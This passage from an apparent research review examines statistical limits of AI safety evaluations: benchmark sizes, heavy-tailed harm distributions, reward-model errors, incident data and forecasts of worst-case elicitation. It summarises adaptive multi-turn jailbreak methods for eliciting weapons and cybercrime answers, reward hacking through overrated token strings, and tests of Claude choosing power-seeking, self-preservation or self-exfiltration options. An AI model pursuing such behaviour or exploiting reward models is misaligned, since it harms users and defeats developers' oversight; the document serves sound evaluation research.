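Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items. A model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing every item in each of seven suites. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would exceed 5% on all eight suites. The model would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and all 2,100 items of the largest suite 12% of the time. Comparing two models is harder than testing one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take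 about 3,700 prompts per model.

### Testing the argument

The harm rates in this audit are assumptions. As Kaur acknowledges, only the number of items differs between suites in the calculations, so the audit compares their sizes and doesn't show how dangerous any model is. Two of the suites aren't designed to elicit harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers use them to support the same kind of claim.

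Once the evaluator has fixed the factor, the boundary of 1.4 × 10^(-5) depends mainly on the budget. Lowering the acceptable rate to zero would only halve the boundary. But the boundary is inversely proportional to the number of independent trials, which may exceed 100,000 in automated testing. Angell and colleagues sampled over three million answers to their 313 queries. If those answers were independent trials, the boundary would be about 4 × 10^(-7), but they were not independent draws from a population of queries. Kaur likewise counts prompts built from shared templates as fewer trials than there are prompts, and counts a whole campaign of adaptive red-teaming as one trial.

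Even a larger budget would not be enough for a large deployment. At the original boundary, a billion uses would produce about 14,000 harmful outputs, or 7,000 under the "acceptable" hypothesis. For an event that happens once in a billion uses, halving the odds takes 1.4 billion clean trials.

Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This comparison is easy to misread because both results are evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure also favors the lower rate. Kaur's formulas imply that a clean result outweighs a failure that favors the higher rate only when that higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

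The bigger limitation is that pass/fail results don't record how severe each failure is. Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 uses. Each failure of the first costs $1,000, while losses from the second follow a Pareto law with alpha = 1 and a minimum of $1,000. A pass/fail test can't distinguish them, yet a billion uses of the second model would typically include a loss of around $100 million. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

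Kaur suggests that a more sensitive scoring rule can move a category of harm above the boundary. For example, an evaluator could count borderline answers as failures, which makes failures more common and a clean result more informative, but only about borderline answers. Catastrophic answers are no more frequent than borderline ones, which gives the same limit of 3/n as before. To conclude that they are much rarer, the evaluator has to assume a tail model that relates mild failures to severe ones.

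### Which inputs does a bound cover?

All these limits also assume that the test and the deployment have the same distribution of inputs. Kaur shows that they can fail completely when the distributions differ. Suppose a model fails on every input in some group and on no others. If that group almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the deployment, the test will show few or no failures, and the deployed model will fail almost every time.

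An assumption linking the two distributions can fix this. If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment's failure rate is at most c times the test's. With 10,000 trials without a failure and c = 100, the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. If an attacker sends the same rare prompt repeatedly, c may be so large that the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries, by two different measures of similarity. These were ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are. In their example, Claude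 3 Haiku refused 98% of self-harm requests and 85% of requests for sexual content. Because the second kind is over a hundred times as common, their formula implies that the model answers one self-harm request in about 90,000 queries and one request for sexual content in about 110. (Their table gives a lower frequency for sexual content, which does not match the formula.)

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, deal with the problem by stating the distribution explicitly. They took 68 scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and wrote 100 queries for each that approach a harmful request indirectly, for instance by asking about a related person or book. They linked queries with similar meanings into a network, then drew five-query conversations from it in four ways:

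- They picked queries at random and put a *jailbreak*, text designed to get around safety training, in front of about a fifth of them.
- They moved from one query to a related one.
- They did the same, but ended on a query close to the harmful request.
- They moved towards the harmful request when the model answered and away from it when the model refused.

For each scenario and method, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether the model gave a catastrophic response, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. Each conversation starts afresh, so the 50 trials are independent even when the queries depend on the model's replies. The table shows the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime scenarios.

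| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Related queries | Related, harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the upper limit with random queries is below the lower limit with adaptive ones. An evaluator who ran only the random version and treated its upper limit as the worst case would have underestimated an attack built from the same 100 queries. The most dangerous method also varies by model, and DeepSeek-R1 failed most often with random queries and jailbreaks. These limits are medians across scenarios, so the upper limits were higher for many individual scenarios.

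The intervals are also wide. Nova Premier's 0–7% comes from 50 conversations with no failures, and a failure rate of 7% would mean 70 million catastrophic responses in a billion such conversations. In a popular account of the work, also called *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, the researchers criticise existing benchmarks for lacking "confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks". But their own method bounds the average failure rate over conversations drawn in a stated way, not the failure rate for the worst conversation or how much harm a catastrophic response could do.

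The lower limits carry over to attackers much better than the upper ones. If random queries with jailbreaks make DeepSeek-R1 fail at least 72% of the time in some scenario, an attacker can achieve that rate by copying the method. The upper limit for Nova Premier may not hold against an attacker who uses an untested method.

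## Are measured AI harms heavy-tailed?

An evaluator can't set an upper limit on severity from trials alone and also needs evidence about the tail. Researchers have found that toxicity scores and the reward scores used in training mostly look light-tailed, while cyber losses look so heavy-tailed that their mean may be infinite. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities measured on different scales.

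### One set of scores, several tail shapes

Just as taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, squaring a severity changes its tail index from alpha to alpha/2.

A score between 0 and 1 can't have a Pareto tail, because its tail function is zero above 1. But it can acquire one if the evaluator changes the scale. Suppose the chance that a score s comes within u of 1 is u^2. Then:

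- s itself has xi = -1/2, the shape of a tail with a ceiling.
- The *logit* of s, log(s/(1 - s)), has an exponential tail, so xi is 0.
- 1/(1 - s) exceeds x with probability x^(-2), a Pareto tail with alpha = 2 and xi = 1/2.

All three versions rank the answers in the same order. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and uses the Hill estimator to measure how densely they cluster near 1. It calls a prompt "heavy-tailed" when many of its answers score close to the maximum. This is a reasonable definition for choosing among answers, but no answer in such a tail is vastly better or worse than the rest.

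If a score only ranks outputs, the data do not favour one of these tail shapes over another. Dollar losses can be added, so two losses of $1 million equal one of $2 million, but nobody knows how many answers with a toxicity score of 0.5 are as bad as one with a score of 0.99. A claim that AI harm is heavy-tailed therefore needs a unit that can be added, such as deaths or dollars.

Even with real units, whether a harm looks heavy-tailed depends on which quantity is measured. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that pandemic deaths have a Pareto tail with alpha below 1, while their exponential growth rate is thin-tailed. An average of growth rates would therefore look normal even though the average number of deaths would be unstable.

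### Five checks on toxicity scores

Zhou asked whether two language models could be equally toxic on average and in their worst tenth of outputs but still differ in tail shape. Zhou had four open models each complete 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings. The models were Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion). Detoxify, an automated classifier, estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

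Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five checks for any comparison of two models:

- Their average scores match to within a stated tolerance.
- The averages of their worst tenths also match.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
- Each estimate of xi changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points.

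A pair that passes these checks counts as different only if the 95% intervals for xi don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

The number of exceedances needed, n, follows from the standard error of a fitted xi, (1 + xi)/sqrt(n). The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error sqrt(2) times as large. To detect a true difference 80% of the time with a 5% test, that difference has to be at least 2.8 standard errors, so

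n ≥ 15.7 (1 + xi)^2 / (difference in xi)^2.

When xi is near 0, detecting a difference of 0.10 in xi between models takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting half that difference takes four times as much data. Heavier tails also require more data: at xi = 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 exceedances per model, or 113,000 prompts.

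### Three false positives

Zhou's pilot run used 2,000 prompts and one model, Qwen, with and without random noise added to its inputs. The estimates of xi were 0.97 with moderate noise and 0.69 without, a difference of 0.28. All the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.916 and 0.907, a difference of 0.009.

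In those larger samples, all four models appeared to have extremely heavy tails on the probability scale, with xi between about 0.9 and 1.2. Extrapolating any of these fits far enough would give a toxicity probability above 100%. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits, and Zhou refitted the curves to the logits of the scores.

| Model | xi, probability scale, 95th percentile | xi, logit scale, 99th percentile | 95% interval, logit scale |
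|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | -0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | -0.06 | -0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | -0.10 | -0.22 to -0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1.21 | -0.18 | -0.27 to -0.09 |

The two sets of estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the average toxicity was only about 0.003, and for small probabilities the logit is almost the same as the logarithm. An exponential tail in the logit therefore looks like a power law in the probability until the scores get close to 1. Above the 99th percentile, 14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores were higher than 0.9, and the fitted xi on the probability scale fell from 1.21 to -1.01.

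Zhou calls the logit result the "true" shape but also says that the logit needn't be the best transformation. The second statement seems more accurate. The logit removes the score's ceiling and gives a curve that fits, but it doesn't make the score a measure of harm. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a fictional murder threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument. A score that high means the classifier is nearly certain the text is toxic, but it indicates little about how much damage the text would do.

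The third false positive came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds on the logit scale. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and the larger Llama model passed the first four checks and differed by 0.139, with intervals that didn't overlap. An analyst who had tried only that threshold could have published the result. But Qwen's xi there was 0.008, the only positive value in a scan whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17. The comparison failed the stability check.

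### What the toxicity study leaves open

After all five checks, no pair differed in tail shape at any threshold, which is weak evidence that the shapes are equal. Only one pair, again Qwen and the larger Llama model, matched in both average and worst-tenth toxicity. Their tail-shape estimates differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 required to count as a difference.

The final comparison also relied on small samples. Zhou used the 99th percentile because it was the only one of the five thresholds where the fitted curve passed for all four models. That leaves 300 exceedances from 30,000 prompts, fewer than the 500 the third check requires. By Zhou's formula, samples of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. An ordinary test would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than a quarter of the time.

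With 1,500 exceedances per model, the pass rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of simulations. When there was no true difference, it reported one in at most 4% of simulations at any sample size. A true difference of exactly 0.10 passed only about 46% of the time, because roughly half of the estimates fall below the required minimum. Zhou therefore treats 1,570 exceedances as necessary but not sufficient.

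Zhou also rescored the completions by how improbable each one was under another language model. This score has no upper limit, but the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds tried. The highest-scoring completions were a mixture of JavaScript fragments, stray end markers and odd instructions, none of them especially harmful.

These results come from four fairly small models, one set of prompts and one completion per prompt. Zhou has not yet found a real case where the checks confirm a difference. The procedure is useful for screening claims about tail shape, but its results for toxicity don't transfer to cyberattacks or weapons.

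### Errors in reward models

Earlier research studied *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Developers usually add a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

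Suppose the original model produces an answer with a reward error above t with probability p, and training raises this probability to 1/t. The average reward rises by at least about 1, since each extra answer adds t or more. The KL divergence from the original model is roughly (1/t) log(1/(tp)). If the errors have a Pareto tail with alpha = 2, then p is t^(-2) and the divergence is (log t)/t, or about 0.007 when t is 1,000. The divergence approaches zero as t grows, so a model can get a large reward without becoming more useful and while barely changing from the original. With an exponential tail, p is e^(-t) and the divergence stays near 1.

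Kwa and colleagues then used two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random strings and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify, with Hill estimates that fluctuated around 0.2. A xi near 0.2 wouldn't establish a Pareto-type tail anyway, since lognormal maxima can give the same value.

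Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails. They also noted that a model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can be over the range that matters. Because they measured the reward rather than its error, their result suggests that the error is light-tailed but doesn't prove it.

Later work supports their finding for ordinary use but qualifies it under attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising each reward to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign. This preserved the ranking of the answers but changed the outcome of training. With the usual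 KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token strings that a reward model overrates, including nonsensical ones. Under the KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, with no artificial rescaling. The tail therefore depends on how the inputs are chosen, and a sample of ordinary prompts can miss what an optimiser finds. But a tail that is heavier than normal isn't necessarily Pareto-type, since exponential tails are also heavier than normal ones.

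### When the shape of the scores is the wrong thing to measure

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler use of reward models, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of answer quality, increasing N never lowers the average quality of the chosen answer. If the errors have a power-law tail, the chosen answer becomes no better than a random one as N grows, because the highest score reflects the error more than the quality of the answer.

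The chosen answer's advantage over a random one can take a very large number of answers, N, to disappear. For errors that follow a Student distribution with nu degrees of freedom, which has alpha = nu, the advantage eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(-1/nu). When nu is 2.5, this factor falls to 0.08 by N = 512. When nu is 30, it is still 0.81 at N = 512 and would reach one half only at around a billion answers. In simulations with nu = 30, the quality of the chosen answer was still rising at N = 512, so an experimenter who stopped there would have had no sign of the later decline.

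Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on real data from five tasks with answers that a program could check. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. The spread of scores in the tail was worse than guessing at predicting where a limit on N would help. The correctness of high-scoring answers predicted this well, and ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good.

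Their main measure depends only on how the scores rank, so changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect it. But it requires an independent check of which answers are right. To measure harm this way, an evaluator would instead need a record of what happened after the outputs that a judge scored as most dangerous.

### Cyber losses

Cyber insurers have some of the loss data closest to what an evaluator would want. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined monetary losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 and found tail indices below 1 across business sectors. Tails this heavy have an infinite mean, which according to the study could make cyber risk uninsurable.

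A more recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tail index for a different quantity, the number of victims per event, weighted for the number of claims that year. The study used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. The fitted exponent of 1.74 describes the probability density. The tail index is one lower, about 0.74, so events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer.

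The power law passed a goodness-of-fit test, and on average it also passed when Henderson and colleagues refitted it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. They continued with the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. The standard error of the tail index would be about 0.06 if the fit used every event, and larger if it used only the biggest events.

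The extrapolation is much less certain than the fit. The largest event in the data was the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The researchers expect an event 100 times that size once every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years across the resampled fits. Averaging the return periods gives the most weight to the fits that make such an event rarest, so averaging the yearly frequencies instead would have produced a shorter return period.

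The fit implies one event at least ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. A separate list of cyber catastrophes provides a rough check. It contains nine such events since 1998 if MOVEit cost $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, so either the risk has since fallen or the fit is too optimistic.

Their conversion to money also assumes that losses are proportional to the number of victims. They value MOVEit at $2 billion and scale that up to $200 billion for the 206-year event. But the costliest of the four catastrophes in their data ranked only third by number of victims. If losses grow more slowly than victim numbers, the tail is lighter in dollars than in victims. If losses were proportional to the number of victims to the power 0.8, alpha would rise from 0.74 to about 0.93.

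The two studies make a heavy tail plausible for AI systems that attack or disrupt computer networks, because one flaw can reach many victims through shared software. But neither study is about AI or shows how often such systems will cause a loss.

### Heavy tails with a cap

No war or pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the number of deaths has a finite mean whatever the fitted tail index. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) studied 565 armed conflicts since the year 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. The raw data looked as if they came from a distribution with an infinite mean.

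To deal with the cap, they replace each casualty count Y by

Z = L - H log[(H - Y)/(H - L)],

where L is the smallest count and H the largest possible one. As Taleb and Cirillo (2015) explain in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, this removes the upper limit smoothly, unlike simply cutting the distribution off. With H at 8 billion, a war with 80 million casualties hardly changes, but one with 7.9 billion becomes about 35 billion. The analyst fits an extreme value distribution to Z, where no cap interferes, and converts the result back. The resulting mean for wars was finite but at least 1.5 times the average of the observed conflicts.

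Capping losses makes their mean finite, but it can still be hard to estimate. Suppose an AI agent's losses follow a Pareto distribution with alpha = 0.75 and a minimum of $1,000, capped at $1 trillion. The true mean is about $710,000. The largest loss in 10,000 trials would typically be around $215 million, and if losses were capped there instead, the mean would be only about $83,000. A red team's average over those trials would usually be several times too low, because most of the true mean comes from losses the team is unlikely to see.

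Raising the cap to $10 trillion would increase the mean by nearly 80%, but samples of 10,000 trials would look almost identical. As Cirillo and Taleb (2020) write in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, "no model will be able to see the difference" between a very distant limit and none.

The cap also changes long-range forecasts. In this example, the return level reaches $1 trillion at about 5.6 million uses. For a billion uses, the uncapped Pareto formula gives $1 quadrillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

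The shape of the distribution can be disputed even when the historical record is long. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) proposes a lognormal distribution as the alternative for pandemic deaths. A lognormal has a finite mean without any cap, so the two sides disagree about whether the mean is finite only because deaths are capped.

### AI incident databases

Databases of AI incidents have grown quickly, but few record harm in real units. The MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. It rates each one for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, and separately for direct, indirect and inferred effects. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses these ratings to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is. The ratings only rank incidents, so they can't be used to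 estimate a tail index for deaths or dollars.

Severe incidents are also scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025. Reviewers had rated 96% of them negligible or minor, and only three "substantial". Three events are too few to estimate how heavy the tail is. The paper recommends a standard severity scale like those already used for road injuries.

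*RiskNet* (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident. The number of reports measures attention rather than harm, since a celebrity deepfake can attract more articles than a fatal error in a hospital.

Attention also affects which incidents a database contains. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of such data. This bias can make a tail look heavier than it is. If the chance of an incident being reported grows like severity to the power b, a true tail index of alpha appears as alpha - b. With alpha = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the recorded losses would seem to have an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. The distortion ends only at severities where every incident is reported.

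Insurers of AI agents face the same shortage of data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses conventional cyber incidents instead, and matches 10,036 of 10,037 to at least one type of loss that an agent might cause. The study makes the distinction that this result supports its list of loss types but doesn't provide claim frequencies for agents.

### From red-team scores to realised harm

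To use any of this evidence, an evaluator would want a dataset that records how a red team scored each failure, how often the same failure occurred in deployment, and how much harm it caused. The incident data described above don't link red-team results to deployment in this way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest, comparing 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures of the companies that built or deployed the systems, but it matches them by type of risk, not by individual red-team trial. Incident databases also don't record how many uses passed without harm, so evaluators can't calculate the probability of harm per use from them.

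Yu and colleagues criticise developers for treating refusal rates and similar benchmark scores as real-world outcomes. They note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

The missing conversion from scores to losses can determine the tail index by itself. Suppose a judge's logit scores above some threshold have an exponential tail with mean 1, much like the toxicity scores. If each extra point doubles the eventual loss, the losses have a Pareto tail with alpha = 1/log 2, or about 1.44, and a finite mean. If each extra point triples the loss, the same scores give an alpha of about 0.91 and an infinite mean.

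## How well have tail forecasts predicted language-model failures?

Researchers can't yet check forecasts of the largest harm an AI system will cause, because they have no usable record of the losses, but they can check forecasts of elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a specified behaviour. With 100,000 queries, they can use 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the rest, then compare the forecast with the measured value.

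### A straight line through ten points

Jones and colleagues ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Claude models. Their forecast has four steps:

- Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
- Convert each p into a score, -log(-log p). A probability of one in a million has a score of -2.6, one half has a score of 0.4, and 99% has a score of 4.6.
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each one.
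- Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert it back into a probability.

The resulting return level is a forecast of the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The same line also gives the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. It gives the *aggregate risk* too, which is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once.

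They justify taking the logarithm twice by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This is consistent with extreme value theory but isn't implied by it, because the largest scores could also have a Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

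### Results on Claude

For misuse, Jones and colleagues picked 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries for each. In most tests, they measured the probability that a model would answer with one fixed sentence containing the key information. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas estimating a small probability from sampled answers can take thousands. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000.

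The test for misaligned actions used 107 two-option questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its weights or other important information elsewhere). Claude 3.5 Sonnet received these questions under 100,000 system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to -log p. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

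| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When misuse forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

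In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates how the method can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer don't reveal it.

The errors for misaligned actions look small partly because many of the probabilities were already high and could not rise much further. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. A developer needs a forecast most when no evaluated system prompt has pushed the probability of the misaligned option above 0.5, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

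They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that came closer to real misuse. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key word. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst evaluated query would remain the worst. When only the deployment set contained a query with a probability above 0.5 of producing the key word, they had forecast it 75% of the time. This is encouraging, although the probabilities were much higher than in the main misuse tests and the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries.

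A more practical test used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecast-based choice was correct 79% of the time.

The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. But even a perfect estimate of a return level is below the true maximum about 63% of the time. Compared with 63% rather than 50%, the straight line's forecasts tend to be well above the return level, and the log-normal fit is less biased than it first appears. The log-normal fit's underestimates were larger, though, and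 average log error weights underestimates and overestimates equally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a loss function that lets evaluators penalise underestimates more heavily.

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, and they drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluations. They expect larger deployments to need only "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". That is true of the distance on the plot, but the error grows with that distance. Forecasting from 10,000 queries to a billion extends the line about twice as far beyond its ten points as forecasting from 1,000 to 90,000, so the same error in slope shifts the forecast score about twice as much.

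### From exponential scores to Pareto tails

A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail. The chance that a score exceeds s is C e^(-alpha s), where -alpha is the slope of the line. Now define Y = 1/(-log p). The score is the logarithm of Y, so

P(Y > y) = P(score > log y) = C y^(-alpha).

So Y has a Pareto tail with index alpha. Its return level for n queries is (Cn)^(1/alpha), which means that

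-log(worst p) ≈ (Cn)^(-1/alpha).

With alpha = 3, a thousand times more queries would divide -log p by 10, raising the worst elicitation probability from 10^(-10) to 0.1.

The Hill estimator, Weissman's extrapolation and the second-order rate therefore apply to Y as they would to dollar losses. If the tail of Y is C y^(-alpha) (1 + D y^(-beta)), its logarithm is a straight line in the score plus a curved term of about D e^(-beta × score). The line is accurate only at scores high enough to make that term negligible.

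The curve approaches a straight line when Y is large, that is, when elicitation probabilities are close to 1. Most of the probabilities in the misuse tests were far lower. As p rises from 10^(-12) to 10^(-2), Y only rises from 0.04 to 0.22. If beta is 1, the correction at Y = 0.1 is ten times D, which is not small. Extreme value theory therefore gives little reason to expect a straight line in this range. Where a line does fit there, the fit is an empirical regularity of these models and queries, and could fail for others.

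Statisticians often describe unknown probabilities with a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to p^(a-1) (1 - p)^(b-1). With this distribution, Y has a Pareto-type tail with alpha = b and, in general, beta = 1. For a = 0.4 and b = 4, the absolute slope of the tail is 3.57 at the one-in-a-thousand query and 3.93 at the one-in-a-million query, approaching its limit of 4. The gap shrinks like n^(-1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many queries.

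With only ten points, sampling error is a bigger problem. A Hill fit to ten exceedances has a relative standard error of 1/sqrt(10), or 32%. Suppose the eleventh-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 10^(-8) and alpha is 5. The forecast for 90,000 queries is then about 0.009. If the estimate of 1/alpha is one standard error too low or too high, the forecast becomes 0.0007 or 0.046. An evaluator could be wrong by a factor of ten even if the tail were perfectly straight.

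### When the forecast is too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) calculated the error of the regression that Jones and colleagues use. With 44 evaluation queries, 891 deployment queries and an exactly exponential tail, the root-mean-square error is slightly larger than the whole rise in score being extrapolated. The error is 3.2 times the amount by which the score rises when queries become e times rarer, while the rise from the one-in-44 query to the one-in-891 query is 3.0 times that amount.

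The forecasts are also too high on average in this case. The average forecast equals the expected worst score for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This is because the regression puts each ranked score at a fixed depth in the tail, but the true depth is random and, on average, further out. The fitted line therefore rises too fast, which probably accounts for some of the overestimates on Claude. Adjusting the depths removes the bias and reduces the mean squared error from 10.4 to about 7. Of the remaining error, 1.6 comes from the randomness of the deployment maximum, which no forecast can remove.

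Schwarzer and Niekum then tested this kind of forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that it could also be too low. For 85,601 prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 evaluation prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst-case probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

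These figures come from one behaviour and a very small evaluation set, and they use the deployment size with the worst result for each model. But larger evaluation sets don't always solve the problem. In one example, chosen for its large error, a line through the top 50 of 250 scores gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

One possible cause is a tail heavier than exponential, in which scores rise faster than the line. Another is a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest, because a curve fitted to the evaluation scores cannot account for such prompts if the evaluation contains none. A kind that makes up 0.32% of prompts has an 87% chance of not appearing among 44 evaluation prompts and a 94% chance of appearing among 891 deployment prompts.

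Forecasts can also be too high. In tests with 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for both response length and toxicity score. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores were close to an upper limit, where the tail flattens but the line keeps rising. For the offensive-word score, with deployments ten times as large as evaluations, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. An evaluator with only one of these sample sizes couldn't have known whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

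They also tested distribution shift, which Jones and colleagues left out. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from other kinds. The typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They designed the game to make forecasting hard, so these numbers don't show how large the error would be in an ordinary deployment, although real attackers do change their queries.

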